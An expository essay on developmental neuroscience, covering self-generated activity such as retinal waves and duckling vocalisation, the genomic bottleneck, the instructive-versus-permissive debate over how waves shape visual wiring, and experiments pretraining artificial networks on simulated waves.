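# How Young Animals Generate Their Own Training Data, and What This Contributes to Their Values

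## What it means for an animal to make its own training data

Young animals produce much of the experience from which their nervous systems develop. Their nerve cells fire before any outside stimulus reaches them, their limbs move before they are of any use, and their early sounds and movements change what they later hear, see and feel. In machine learning, training data is the examples a network learns from. By analogy, an animal's self-generated data is the experience that results from its own activity.

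The mouse is a simple example. Its eyelids stay shut until about two weeks after birth, but its retinas are active throughout. Maccione, Hennig and colleagues (2014), in *Following the ontogeny of retinal waves*, took retinas from mice between two and fifteen days old, laid each one on a chip with 4,096 electrodes and kept it in the dark. Bursts of firing, called retinal waves, still swept across the tissue. According to *A toolbox for navigating and analyzing the spatiotemporal properties of retinal waves*, they start before birth and come about once a minute in the first days after it. In the living pup, the waves travel on to the midbrain and the visual cortex, and *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* reports that the cortex is active less often after the eye is removed. The pup's visual system therefore has patterned input well before the pup has seen anything.

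### Why a genome cannot list a brain's connections

One reason to expect development to make use of such activity is that the genome is small. A human genome has about 3 billion base pairs. Each position holds one of four chemical letters, and two binary digits are enough to pick one of four, so the most it can hold is

3 × 10⁹ × 2 = 6 × 10⁹ bits,

or about 750 megabytes.

The human cortex has roughly 16 billion neurons, by the figure in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, and Nowinski (2024), in *On human nanoscale synaptome*, cites an estimate of 1.5 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions through which neurons signal to one another. An entry in a list of connections has to name at least the neuron at the far end. Picking one neuron out of 16 billion takes log₂(1.6 × 10¹⁰), or about 34 bits. The whole list then comes to

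1.5 × 10¹⁴ × 34 ≈ 5 × 10¹⁵ bits,

around 850,000 times what the genome could hold if it did nothing but describe the cortex. Even a small piece of cortex is too much. The reconstruction in *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* contains more than 200,000 cells and 0.5 billion synapses. At 18 bits a synapse, a list for that one piece would take 9 billion bits, more than an entire human genome.

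Other estimates use different counts but reach a similar result. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, calculates that specifying the connections of the whole brain, with 10¹¹ neurons and a thousand synapses on each, would take 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory's *The next evolution of AI begins with ours* puts the cortex at 280 terabytes, about 400,000 times what the genome can hold. Zador calls this mismatch the genomic bottleneck. It does not affect every animal. The worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons, so a complete table of which neuron connects to which needs only 302², or about 91,000 bits, and its genome can hold about 200 million.

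The genome is too small to list every connection in the brain, but that does not mean experience must supply the missing 5 × 10¹⁵ bits, because the wiring may follow rules that take much less information to state. The single rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size. Genomes hold richer rules, such as which molecular tags appear on which cells, so that growing nerve fibres can find their targets. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) accordingly treats the genome as a compressed record of ancestral experience, which development unpacks.

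*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) tested how much ability can survive that kind of compression, using pairs of artificial networks. The large network does a task, such as naming handwritten digits. The small network stands in for the genome. It takes the labels of any two neurons in the large network and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Training alternates between the two. The large network trains briefly on the task, the small one learns to reproduce the resulting connection strengths as closely as it can, and its imperfect copy becomes the large network's next starting point. After 500 rounds, the researchers tested the large network with the copied strengths and no further training.

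For the digits, a "genome" of 1,973 numbers encoded a network of 636,010 numbers, a 322-fold compression. The untrained network identified 94% of digits correctly, compared with 98% for a fully trained one and 10% for guessing. Shuffling the generated strengths reduced accuracy to chance, so their arrangement mattered, not only their range. On a harder task, sorting colour photographs into ten categories, a network generated with 92-fold compression was 76% accurate before training, compared with 89% after full training.

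This was only a head start, since the networks then improved at the same rate as networks that began with random connections. Compression also helped in other ways. Early layers regenerated from the small network sped up learning on pictures of house numbers more than a direct copy of the photograph network's early layers did. A simulated cheetah that learned to run from scratch often tumbled on its head or slid on its back. With compressed wiring it ran normally, though the compression there was only about fivefold.

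Compression of a few hundredfold, or a few thousandfold in the video games the team also tried, is still far from the biological figure. The procedure also writes what the large network has learned directly back into the "genome", and Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that biological inheritance does not do this. The small network also outputs all the connection strengths at once, with no period of development. The result makes it credible that compact rules can encode real ability, but it does not show what activity during development might add.

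Activity might let a genome specify the brain's wiring with less information. The genome could encode a generator of activity and a rule for changing connections in response to it. Shuvaev and colleagues cite an early model in which simple rules of this kind are enough to organise the visual cortex into columns of cells that respond to lines of the same orientation. A retina that produces waves, feeding synapses that strengthen when cells fire together, would need only two fairly short specifications instead of one enormous table of connections.

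### Three kinds of learning and the data they need

A rule for changing connections needs data. Zador describes the three kinds of learning used in machine learning, which require very different data.

Unsupervised learning, which works from correlation or prediction, needs only input with some regularity in it. The learner picks up which things occur together, or predicts what will come next and corrects itself against what does. It does not have to act, and nobody has to grade its predictions. Retinal waves seem suitable for this kind of learning because neighbouring cells fire at nearly the same time, so the timing indicates which cells are neighbours.

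To learn from reward, which is called reinforcement learning, an animal must act and vary what it does. It also needs a reward signal, an internal signal that makes it more or less likely to repeat what it just did. The signal indicates how good an action was but not which action would have been better, so the animal has to find that out by trying others.

Supervised learning has the strictest data requirements, because every example must come with the correct answer. Zador mentions a system for answering questions about pictures that trained on more than 10 million question-and-answer pairs. A child who asked one question a second, day and night, would need almost four months to collect as many. Children plainly do not learn to recognise objects that way. But the answer does not always have to come from a teacher. An infant who sends a command to an arm can feel where the arm ends up, and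 can use that result to correct a prediction.

Spiders hunt as soon as they hatch and colts walk within hours. Zador concludes that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules in the genome and owes little to clever learning of any kind. This is a fair warning that an activity that looks like practice may contribute nothing. Only an experiment that removes or alters the activity can show whether it contributes anything.

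### Where self-generated data comes from

An experience counts as self-generated data if it would not have occurred had the animal been inert. Sunlight on an open eye does not count, and neither does a mother's call that reaches a chick through the eggshell. Self-generated data comes from four sources.

Activity inside the nervous system is the most self-contained. Nothing outside the animal contributes to the pattern of a retinal wave, so its structure must come from the genome, the physics of the tissue and chance. The wave can prepare the visual system for regularities that held for the animal's ancestors, but it contains no information about the pup's own nest.

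An animal's own movements do give it new information, at least about its body. *Developmental and dynamic systems* retells an example that the psychologist Gilbert Gottlieb found in mallard ducks. Newly hatched mallards strongly prefer the call a mallard mother uses to lead her brood from the nest, even if they were incubated in isolation. Gottlieb noticed that ducklings begin to vocalise in the egg. When he prevented this, the preference disappeared, so it had depended on sounds the ducklings made themselves. Gottlieb (1987), in *A comparison of malleable and critical periods of perceptual development*, then showed that these silenced embryos would come to prefer the call of a wood duck or a chicken if they heard it at the right stage.

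Other animals can also be a source of data when the young animal provokes a response from them. When a baby babbles and a parent promptly answers, the answer is a contingent response, because it would not have come otherwise. In *Social interaction with siblings is necessary for visual imprinting*, Lickliter and Gottlieb (1985) let day-old ducklings follow a stuffed mallard hen for half an hour. On the next two days the ducklings preferred that hen to a stuffed hen of another species, but only if they had also had social contact with other ducklings. Siblings would be in the nest whatever the duckling did, so only the behaviour it provokes in them counts as its own data. This experiment does not separate the effect of that behaviour from the effect of company alone.

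Finally, an animal can select what it is exposed to. The world supplies the content, and the animal's behaviour determines which content it gets and how much. Dyer, Lickliter and Gottlieb (1989), in *Maternal and peer imprinting in mallard ducklings*, found that ducklings developed a visual preference for the model hen only if they actively followed her. Following is also a movement with its own consequences, so one behaviour can fall into two categories.

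The order of the data may matter as well as its source. A curriculum orders training data so that earlier material prepares the learner for later material. Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026) use one in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, a follow-up to the work of Shuvaev and colleagues. Their network receives a stream of ones and zeros and outputs whether the most recent digits add up to an odd or an even number. The task starts with the last two digits. Once the network is right more than 98% of the time, the researchers add a copy of the module that solved the problem and extend the task to three digits, then four, and so on up to forty.

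Some sequences in development resemble a curriculum. Maccione and colleagues saw that from about the tenth day, retinal waves stopped following random paths over large areas and began repeating paths within a few small hotspots. The early waves are part of a curriculum only if they make the later ones more useful. To show that, an experimenter would need to change the order and find that something went wrong.

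### Values, skills and perceptions

A value is a lasting disposition to seek or avoid something for its own sake. A rat that presses a lever only as long as food comes out values the food and not the lever. A value persists from one occasion to the next, unlike a reward signal, which is momentary.

Perception and skill are also different from values. A duckling might tell a mallard's call from a chicken's without preferring either, or walk well without wanting to go anywhere. Experiments tend not to separate these, because an animal that fails to approach something may not have recognised it, may be unable to reach it, or may not want to. Gottlieb's silenced ducklings help distinguish them. After exposure to a chicken's call, the ducklings preferred it to a mallard's, so they could evidently tell the calls apart and act on the difference. The exposure had changed which call they favoured.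 Whether that preference amounts to a value depends on how long it lasts and whether it is more than attraction to a familiar sound.

In 1908 the psychologist William McDougall described an instinct as a disposition to notice a certain kind of object, feel a particular excitement on perceiving it, and have an impulse to act towards it. The experience an animal generates for itself could make it better at noticing these objects without changing the excitement or the impulse. The animal would then pursue different things, or pursue the same things more accurately, but what it finds attractive would stay the same.

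### What "innate" means

Scientists have disagreed about the word "innate" for well over a century. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009) recounts, the biologist Patrick Bateson listed six meanings, including present at birth, shared by all members of a species, adapted by evolution and not learned. Bateson and the philosopher Matteo Mameli later collected twenty-six candidate definitions and thought eight were worth keeping. Writers go wrong when they show that a trait is innate in one sense and then assume it is innate in another. *New thinking, innateness and inherited representation* gives a typical example, which moves from "this trait is an adaptation" to "it is innate" to "it does not depend on learning", and describes the inference as highly unreliable.

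Konrad Lorenz and other early students of animal behaviour raised animals without any apparent opportunity to learn a behaviour, and if it appeared anyway, they called it innate. In 1953 the psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected that such an experiment shows only that the things withheld were unnecessary. For example, Zador cites deer mice that dig the burrows typical of their own species even when raised by foster mothers of another. This rules out lessons from the mother, but the pups' own early digging may still contribute. Mallards from isolated eggs would also have passed Lorenz's test, and only silencing them revealed that they needed to hear their own calls.

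Here, an innate activity is one that develops reliably without being learned, though it may need a normal environment. The philosopher Richard Samuels defends a similar definition. Something can be acquired without being learned, like a scratch, which is the example in *Innateness*. "Normal" is vague, and an activity that doesn't depend on one part of the environment may still depend on another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes cowbirds whose song depends little on the songs of other males but a good deal on how females react during courtship. A claim that something is innate is therefore most useful when it specifies what the experimenters removed from the animal's environment.

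By this standard, retinal waves are innate, and present evidence suggests that the duckling's calling inside the egg is too. The preference for the mother's call is harder to classify. Nearly every mallard acquires it without being taught or having met its mother, but it depends on the embryo making and hearing its own calls. A trait can be universal in a species and still depend on experience, if each member reliably produces that experience for itself.

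## Retinal waves: does spontaneous activity teach, or only permit growth?

Retinal waves reach the brain along the axons of retinal ganglion cells, the only neurons that carry signals out of the eye. In mice, most of these axons run to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps turn the eyes and head towards things. Others run to the dorsal lateral geniculate nucleus, the part of the thalamus that relays vision to the cortex. In adults, neighbouring ganglion cells connect to neighbouring target cells in both places, forming a map of the retina (a retinotopic map), and axons from the left and right eyes end in separate territories. In newborn mice, the map is rough, with each axon spreading over too much of the target, and axons from the two eyes overlap.

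The connections sharpen before the eyes open, while the waves are occurring, and disrupting the waves often disrupts the connections. Neuroscientists have disagreed about why. The pattern of the waves might determine which connections survive. Alternatively, growing axons might need activity of any pattern, while chemical signals guide them.

### Three stages of waves

The first waves cross the mouse retina about three days before birth, when the retina has no chemical synapses. Voufo, Chen and colleagues recorded them in whole retinas using calcium signals, which rise when cells fire (*Circuit mechanisms underlying embryonic retinal waves*, 2023). The waves travelled at an average of 181 micrometres a second, and a given patch of retina was typically active again after about 80 seconds. A single wave covered between 6% and 90% of the retina. Activity spread partly through gap junctions,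 pores that connect the insides of neighbouring cells, and partly through acetylcholine that cells released into the fluid around them. Blocking either route nearly eliminated the waves.

From birth until about the tenth day, starburst amacrine cells in the inner retina drive a second stage of waves. Tarchick, Clute and Renna (2023) simulated the mechanism in *Modeling cholinergic retinal waves*. Occasionally a starburst cell fires a burst without any input and releases acetylcholine. This excites the starburst cells around it, which release acetylcholine in turn, spreading the activity. It also excites ganglion cells, whose axons carry the burst to the brain. After its burst, a starburst cell is hard to excite for a while. *Spatiotemporal Features of Retinal Waves Instruct the Wiring of the Visual Circuitry* (Arroyo and Feller, 2016) reports that ganglion cells stay silent for one or two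 minutes between bursts. Voufo and colleagues measured a wave speed of 177 micrometres a second for this stage, almost the same as before birth.

Around the tenth day bipolar cells take over and, using the transmitter glutamate, drive a third stage of waves until the eyes open. In the mature eye, these cells pass signals from the light receptors to the ganglion cells. Third-stage waves are the fastest in the recordings by Maccione and colleagues, who also found that waves grow denser with age. Early waves skip many of the cells in their path, but by the ninth day waves recruit most of them. In a retina that the team kept alive for three days, the hotspots of the third stage disappeared from some places and appeared in others. *Glutamatergic Retinal Waves* (Kerschensteiner, 2016) describes a new regularity in the timing of third-stage activity. Some ganglion cells will later respond to light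 coming on and others to light going off. As a third-stage wave passes, neighbouring cells of these two types fire one after the other instead of together.

### The information in a wave

A wave reaches adjacent cells almost at once and distant cells later or not at all. To measure this, Maccione and colleagues counted how often two electrodes picked up spikes within 50 milliseconds of each other, compared with what chance would produce. This correlation index C fell with the distance x between the electrodes, along a curve of the form

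C(x) = D + A·e^(−x/B).

D is the value for cells that fire independently, A is the extra correlation between immediate neighbours, and B sets how quickly the correlation falls off. Anyone who knew these three numbers could run the formula backwards and estimate the distance between two cells from their firing alone:

x = B·ln(A / (C − D)).

So the waves contain the information needed to build a retinotopic map. To use it, a target neuron needs only a Hebbian rule, under which a synapse strengthens when the cells on both sides of it fire together. Inputs from neighbouring ganglion cells then reinforce one another, because together they make the target neuron fire. An input from far across the retina usually arrives when the target neuron is not firing, and weakens.

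The same rule can separate the two eyes, because each retina starts its own waves. Consider one target neuron with an input of strength w_L from the left eye and one of strength w_R from the right. Measure each eye's activity, x_L and x_R, as a departure from its average, scaled to a variance of 1, and let c be the correlation between them. If the eyes always fire together, c is 1, and if they fire independently, c is 0. The neuron's response is w_L·x_L + w_R·x_R, and the Hebbian rule changes each strength in proportion to the response times that eye's activity. Averaged over many waves, with a learning rate η, this gives

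dw_L/dt = η(w_L + c·w_R)

dw_R/dt = η(w_R + c·w_L).

Left alone, both strengths would grow without limit. Suppose that the neuron can support only a fixed total, and keeps to it by subtracting the same amount from both inputs at every step. The subtraction cancels when one equation is taken from the other, which leaves

d(w_L − w_R)/dt = η(1 − c)(w_L − w_R).

The difference between the eyes grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to 1 − c, so eyes that fired identically would never separate. If the left eye starts with 0.51 of the total and the right with 0.49, the difference of 0.02 has to grow fiftyfold before the left eye alone drives the neuron, which takes ln 50 / η(1 − c). If eyes with uncorrelated activity took one day to separate, eyes with a correlation of 0.5 would take two days, and eyes with a correlation of 0.9 would take ten, about as long as the second stage of waves lasts.

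The result depends on how the neuron limits its total connection strength. If it shrinks both strengths by the same proportion instead of the same amount, the difference between them changes at a rate of −2ηc. Any positive correlation between the eyes then erases the difference, and their inputs separate only if one eye tends to be quiet while the other is active.

### Telling an instructive role from a permissive one

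Activity is instructive if its pattern determines what structure develops, and permissive if development needs the activity but would produce the same structure whatever the pattern. *Retinal waves are likely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections* (Feller, 2009) gives an example of how activity could be permissive. Molecules called ephrins form a gradient across the colliculus and repel incoming axons, but the growing tip of an axon responds to them only if its level of cyclic AMP, a messenger molecule, rises periodically. Waves cause those rises. If that were all they did, the ephrins would determine the layout of the map, and any regular activity would work as well.

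An experimenter can test whether the activity is instructive or only permissive by changing the pattern of firing while keeping the amount the same. The connections will change, in the way the learning rule predicts, only if the activity is instructive. For the two eyes, the rule predicts that the same bursts will mix the inputs when they arrive together and separate them when they arrive at different times.

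Few manipulations separate the pattern of activity from its amount this cleanly. A wave spreads because cells excite one another, so a drug or mutation that interferes with the spread also removes some of the excitation that makes cells fire. Changing the interval between waves changes the total number of spikes. Activity can also be abnormal when the correlation between cells is normal. In *A subset of ipRGCs regulates both maturation of the circadian clock*, researchers genetically removed a class of light-sensitive ganglion cells from mice. The remaining cells were about as well correlated as usual, but their bursts were longer, they fired more spikes overall, and the two eyes' axons did not separate properly.

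### The dispute of 2009

In July 2009 the same journal published two essays on whether waves instruct the separation of inputs from the two eyes in the thalamus. Feller argued that they probably do. *Retinal waves are unlikely to instruct the formation of eye-specific retinogeniculate projections* (Chalupa, 2009) took the opposite view.

Much of the disagreement was over how to interpret the same few experiments. Injecting the drug epibatidine into the eyes of young ferrets had stopped the two eyes' axons from separating, and researchers had believed that the drug silenced the retina. Later recordings showed that it silences only about half of the ganglion cells. The rest keep firing, out of step with one another and, by Chalupa's account, faster than before. Feller pointed out that the result could support either an instructive or a permissive role, since the drug had both destroyed the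 correlations and reduced firing in half the cells. A toxin that kills starburst cells seemed to provide clearer evidence. It weakened the correlation between neighbouring ganglion cells in ferrets, but the two eyes' axons still separated normally. Chalupa took this as evidence against instruction. Feller replied that waves still crossed the treated retinas, so the toxin might have spared whatever part of the pattern matters.

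Feller's own case rested partly on animals whose waves had one feature altered. Reducing the average interval between waves from 100 seconds to 75 did no harm, and neither did a mutation that caused extra, uncoordinated firing between waves. But in a mutant mouse with a wave every 15 seconds, the connections from the two eyes did not stay separate. Feller inferred that the gaps between waves may have to last longer than 15 seconds. That inference is reasonable, though such frequent waves may well also increase the retina's total firing.

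Chalupa also raised a more basic doubt, that the waves might be a by-product of the procedure used to record them. Every recording had come from a retina cut out of the animal, which severs the optic nerve. In 2012 James Ackman and colleagues removed this doubt, at least for the mouse, by imaging the waves in living animals. *An Evolutionarily Conserved Mechanism for Activity-Dependent Visual Circuit Development* recounts that the waves appeared in the ganglion cells and their axon terminals, and that neurons in the colliculus fired in a matching pattern.

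Much of the case for instruction depended on mice that lack the beta-2 subunit of the receptor through which acetylcholine drives second-stage waves. These mice have blurred retinotopic maps, and the inputs from their two eyes are poorly separated. Feller's laboratory had found no waves in their retinas, but Chalupa's had found robust ones, travelling through gap junctions. If Chalupa's recordings were right, an animal could have waves and still fail to separate the inputs from its eyes. Imaging in live pups, which Arroyo and Feller review, later explained both results. The mice have waves that are rare, very large and so fast that they are more like flashes, and they often occur in both eyes together. They are also too weak to make colliculus neurons fire in step with them. The mice's waves are abnormal before birth, too. Voufo and colleagues found that their first-stage waves cover less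 of the retina than normal and travel at only 99 micrometres a second.

The retinal activity in these mice is therefore abnormal in its pattern, its amount and its relation between the eyes, so experiments on them alone cannot settle whether the activity teaches or only permits growth.

### Changing the pattern and the amount separately

More selective experiments followed. In one, *An instructive role for patterned spontaneous retinal activity in mouse visual map* (2011), researchers engineered mice whose waves were cut short but whose overall level of activity was normal. Others removed the receptor from the retina alone, or used optogenetics, in which a light-sensitive protein lets an experimenter make cells fire by shining light on them. These were the main results:

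| Manipulation in mice | Activity | Do the eyes separate? | Is the retinotopic map sharp? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No beta-2 receptor anywhere | Rare, weak flashes, often in both eyes together | Poorly | No |
| The same, with a drug that makes waves more frequent | More frequent flashes | Better | No |
| No beta-2 receptor in the retina | Small local waves, little firing | Poorly | Yes, where only one eye connects |
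| Truncated waves | Small local waves, normal overall activity | Poorly | Yes, where only one eye connects |
| Light drives both eyes in step | Bursts coincide | Poorly | Yes |
| Light drives the eyes out of step, no beta-2 receptor | Bursts alternate | Partly restored | No |

Raising the amount of activity without restoring local waves did not sharpen the retinotopic map, whereas local waves sharpened it even when cells fired little (second and third rows). Another mouse has the receptor in a central strip of its retina but not on either side. Arroyo and Feller report that axons from the strip made precise connections in the colliculus, while those from the sides stayed diffuse. These results are good evidence that local correlation is instructive for the map. Chemical signals also contribute by giving the axons their rough initial positions.

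The separation of the two eyes' axons depends on both the timing and the amount of activity. Stimulating both eyes in step disrupted it, while stimulating them out of step allowed it, as the two-eye model predicts. Chalupa argued from simplicity that chemical signals able to guide axons to roughly the right region might also complete the separation. Those signals should have been intact in both cases, but they evidently did not complete it when the eyes fired together.

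But in the mice with little retinal firing, axons from the two eyes also separated poorly, and making the flashes more frequent helped. Some of this fits the model, in which weaker activity means a smaller variance and therefore slower separation. It also fits a permissive role. The results from the mice with truncated waves are harder to interpret, because overall activity was normal and the axons still failed to separate. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* suggests there may be a threshold, which an eye can reach through either frequent waves or large ones. *Rules for Shaping Neural Connections in the Developing Brain* proposes instead that cells far apart in one eye have to fire together for their axons to be distinguishable from the other eye's. It also notes that nobody had checked whether activity in the two eyes was abnormally correlated in these mice.

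Experiments that change activity in only one eye show that the eyes compete. According to *Retinal Axon Interplay for Binocular Mapping*, increasing wave activity in one eye enlarges its territory in the thalamus at the expense of the other eye, while increasing it in both has no such effect. Chalupa had warned that a result like this need not involve Hebbian learning, because an active axon might grow better than an inactive one. That explanation fits less well with the experiments that stimulated the two eyes in step or out of step, because light activated both eyes in each case.

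Uncoordinated firing between waves was harmless in the mutant mice that Feller cited, but Arroyo and Feller describe toxin experiments in ferrets in which it was the amount of such firing that interfered with the separation of the two eyes' inputs. In ferrets with only one eye, blocking that eye's waves left its territory in the thalamus fragmented, even though there was no other eye to compete with, so waves evidently also help to organise an eye's own axons. When researchers enhanced third-stage waves in ferrets by blocking inhibition in the eye, the connections to the thalamus sharpened abnormally early.

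Some of Chalupa's other objections have partial answers. The theory assumed that the two eyes fire independently, but the few recordings then available from the thalamus of awake ferrets showed correlated firing between layers belonging to different eyes. Imaging in living mice later confirmed that activity in the two eyes is correlated, but only weakly. In the two-eye model with subtraction, a weak correlation slightly slows the separation of the eyes' inputs. In the version where inputs shrink in proportion, it would prevent separation, so the objection still applies to some learning rules.

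Chalupa's argument from anatomy has held up better. In every normal cat examined so far, the eye on the opposite side of the head connects to layer A of the geniculate nucleus and the eye on the same side connects to layer A1. The two-eye model treats both eyes alike, and whichever starts slightly ahead wins, so something other than the waves has to supply that first advantage consistently. Simulations such as the one in *From Retinal Waves to Activity-Dependent Retinogeniculate Map Development* do produce separate layers for each eye, which answers the objection that activity could never cluster the inputs. Mice without the beta-2 receptor suggest that activity can sort the two eyes' axons without reliably putting them in their usual places. The axons in these mice do separate during the second week, when glutamate waves arrive, but into irregular patches.

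By the end of their essays, Feller and Chalupa agreed more than their titles suggest. Feller thought the choice between the two roles might be a false dichotomy, and Chalupa expected activity and molecular signals to work together.

### Waves that resemble forward motion

The wave patterns described so far carry information about the eyes themselves. Xinxin Ge and colleagues (2021), in *Retinal waves prime visual motion detection by simulating future optic flow*, found that for a few days the waves also resemble optic flow, the visual motion an animal will later see as it moves through the world.

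When a mouse runs forward, the scene streams past it from front to back. The lens of the eye inverts the image, so the image of an object ahead falls on the temporal side of the retina, away from the nose, and moves towards the nasal side as the mouse passes the object. Ge and colleagues imaged waves in living pups and found that shortly before eye opening, more waves travelled in this direction than in any other. The bias appears in the last waves driven by acetylcholine and the first driven by glutamate, around the ninth to the eleventh day after birth, and then disappears.

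The waves' preferred direction depends on a circuit that the adult retina uses to detect motion. Some ganglion cells respond strongly to movement in one direction and hardly at all to the reverse, because starburst cells inhibit them, through the transmitter GABA, more from one side than from the other. When an image approaches from the inhibited side, inhibition cancels the excitation and the cell stays quiet. Ge and colleagues found that waves lose their preferred direction without this asymmetric inhibition. When they disrupted the asymmetry over a longer period, neurons in the colliculus did not develop normal responses to the direction of motion.

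If those neurons learn from the direction of the waves, the waves are instructive in a stronger sense. Before the pup has seen anything move, its retina produces a crude version of what it will see when it runs. The directional bias may have other uses too. In the simulation in *Retinal waves align the concentric orientation map in mouse superior colliculus*, directional waves centre a map of preferred line orientations on the point straight ahead of the nose. BCCN Munich's *Benefits of pre-training ANNs with retinal waves* reports that training artificial networks on waves improves their predictions of motion in natural scenes.

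One difficulty is that the circuit that steers the waves also makes retinal cells sensitive to direction. Damage to it could deprive the colliculus of directional signals from the retina, regardless of any effect of the waves. The fault can indeed lie in the retina. *The influence of spontaneous and visual activity on the development of direction* reports that mice without the beta-2 receptor had almost no retinal selectivity for horizontal motion, although their waves had the usual directional bias. Rearing mice without visual experience made little difference. The waves of the first week evidently matter for motion detection, but the directional bias of later waves cannot explain the loss in these mice, and the study could not identify the cause.

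*Acetylcholine Promotes Directionally Biased Glutamatergic Retinal Waves* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2023) reports a different result about the bias, from imaging awake pups nine to eleven days old. In mice without bipolar cells, acetylcholine kept the waves going, but they largely lost their preferred direction. In mice without the beta-2 receptor, activity spread through gap junctions and the bias was again missing. The two studies conflict on whether mice without the receptor have directional waves, and until that is resolved, these mice are a poor test of what pups learn from the waves' direction.

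### Later findings, and evidence from primates

Losing early waves also affects behaviour. Mice, like people, have a reflex that moves the eyes to steady the image when the scene shifts. *Activity-dependent development of synaptic circuits mediates direction selectivity in an axis-specific manner* (Bistrong, Somaiya and colleagues, 2025) reports that in mice without the beta-2 receptor, this reflex worked for vertical motion but failed for horizontal motion. Cells that prefer horizontal motion had also lost much of their lopsided inhibition, while cells that prefer vertical motion had kept it. The experiment shows that part of the motion circuit needs early activity, but it doesn't show which aspect of that activity the circuit needs, because the mutation changes both the pattern and the amount.

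Other features of the retina develop without waves. *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* compared normal mice with mice lacking the receptor and mice reared in the dark, and found that neither waves nor visual experience shaped the layout of the retina's preferences for line orientation. *Nitric oxide refines retinal circuit architecture independently of retinal wave dynamics* (2026) identified a chemical signal that can adjust retinal circuits without acting through the waves. Waves may also influence processes other than wiring. Savage, Bertram and colleagues (2026), in *Developmental synchrony of retinal waves, apoptosis, and angiogenesis in postnatal retina*, found that the places where second-stage waves begin move outwards from the centre of the retina over the first days of life. Blood vessel growth and a zone of dying cells move outwards in step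 with them, but this correlation does not establish which process drives which.

There is less direct evidence from primates, and some of it fits the theory poorly. *Dynamics of spontaneous activity in the fetal macaque retina during development* (2006) showed that monkeys have retinal waves, using retinas from six fetal ages between day 51 and day 76 of a pregnancy that lasts about 165 days. Chalupa, who took part in that work, stressed that waves were most common at day 60 and had become much rarer by days 69 to 76, when axons from the two eyes began to separate in the thalamus. Waves continued at a low rate until at least day 140. A few waves might be enough, but the timing in monkeys gives much less support to an instructive role than the mouse experiments do.

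In humans the evidence is indirect. From about 28 weeks of gestation, electrical recordings from the scalps of premature babies show delta brushes, which are brief bursts of fast rhythm superimposed on slow waves. *Spindle Bursts in Neonatal Rat Cerebral Cortex* likens them to spindle bursts in newborn rats, whose cortex is at a similar stage of development. *Development of spontaneous and sensory evoked network activity in rodent cerebral cortex* reports that retinal waves trigger spindle bursts in the rat's visual cortex. Retinal waves may therefore trigger some delta brushes too.

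A July 2026 study in mice links retinal waves to Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition that affects brain development. People with the syndrome often have misaligned eyes or involuntary eye movements. *Mouse model of Angelman syndrome exhibits reduced retinal activity during development* reports weaker waves between the eighth and eleventh days in mice with the corresponding genetic fault, and proposes that faulty early wiring contributes to the visual problems. The researchers did not record during the first week, when most axon sorting takes place.

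Premature birth exposes the visual system to light weeks early. Children born very early have higher rates of poor visual acuity, and the condition of their eyes does not account for it. Brain injury may be part of the cause. *An early phase of instructive plasticity before the typical onset of sensory experience* suggests that early visual input may also contribute, because the cortex may still be forming its first circuits at that age and some kinds of input may alter them.

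## How much can retinal waves teach a learning network?

Engineers often pretrain a network on one body of data before training it on the data they care about. The pretraining data can be synthetic, meaning that a program generated it. Retinal waves could serve a young visual system in much the same way. Their value to the animal depends on how much they add to what it learns from real scenes once its eyes open.

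Perhaps retinal waves only save time. Mouse pups start running about at roughly the age when their eyes open, and a pup whose visual system began learning on that day would have to rely on poor vision for a while. Waves let the learning start earlier. The cortex goes on learning throughout life, so whatever ten days of waves teach it is only a starting point, which real scenes then revise. On this view, an animal without waves would lag by a few days and then catch up. The resemblance between waves and natural scenes does not count against this view, because the closer the resemblance, the more likely it is that real scenes would have worked equally well.

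But waves might also be better than real scenes for an immature circuit. Unlike the light from a landscape, waves change as the circuit develops, so natural selection could have matched them to what the circuit can learn at each stage. Early input may also have a larger effect than later input, because axons and dendrites are still growing into place and an adult brain is harder to rewire. In mice without the beta-2 receptor, the eye reflex fails for horizontal motion, which suggests that seeing real scenes does not fully make up for abnormal waves, although those mice may lack more than training data.

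Comparing retinal waves directly with real scenes in a newborn animal would require replacing the waves with scenes, but the retina produces waves regardless. In an artificial network, an experimenter can easily swap one for the other.

### Predicting the next frame of a film

May, Dauphin and Gjorgjieva (2025), in *Pre-training artificial neural networks with spontaneous retinal activity improves motion prediction*, gave networks ten frames of a film and trained them to produce the eleventh. Each network had three main layers, loosely modelled on the retina, thalamus and visual cortex. A frame had 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixels, and the error was the average squared difference between the predicted brightness pᵢ of each pixel and its true brightness tᵢ:

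error = (1/4,096) Σ (pᵢ − tᵢ)².

The main film was an animation of what a mouse would see while running down a corridor with patterned walls. The patterns in the test films never appeared in training.

May and colleagues compared four conditions. Some networks started training on the corridor film with random connections. Others trained first on simulated waves that swept mainly from the temporal to the nasal side of the retina, the bias that Ge and colleagues found in mice shortly before eye opening. A third group trained first on waves that grew and shrank without a preferred direction. A fourth group trained first on the directional waves, and then the researchers shuffled the connection strengths within each layer. Shuffling keeps the same strengths but assigns them to different connections, so if pretraining helped only by bringing the strengths into a convenient range, the shuffled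 networks would have benefited too.

Networks with intact wave training learned faster than both the shuffled networks and those that started from random connections. They predicted corridor frames better even before training on any, and they were still ahead after one epoch, a single pass through the training films. But once every network had stopped improving, all four groups performed about equally well, and May and colleagues regard the remaining differences as negligible.

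The wave-trained networks had received more training in total, which might have explained their early lead. To control for this, the researchers cut the wave set to 500 sequences, the size of the corridor set, and replaced the first one, two or four epochs of corridor training with waves. At equal total training time, the networks that had started on waves still made smaller errors for a while, despite having trained less on the corridor. This advantage also disappeared with full training.

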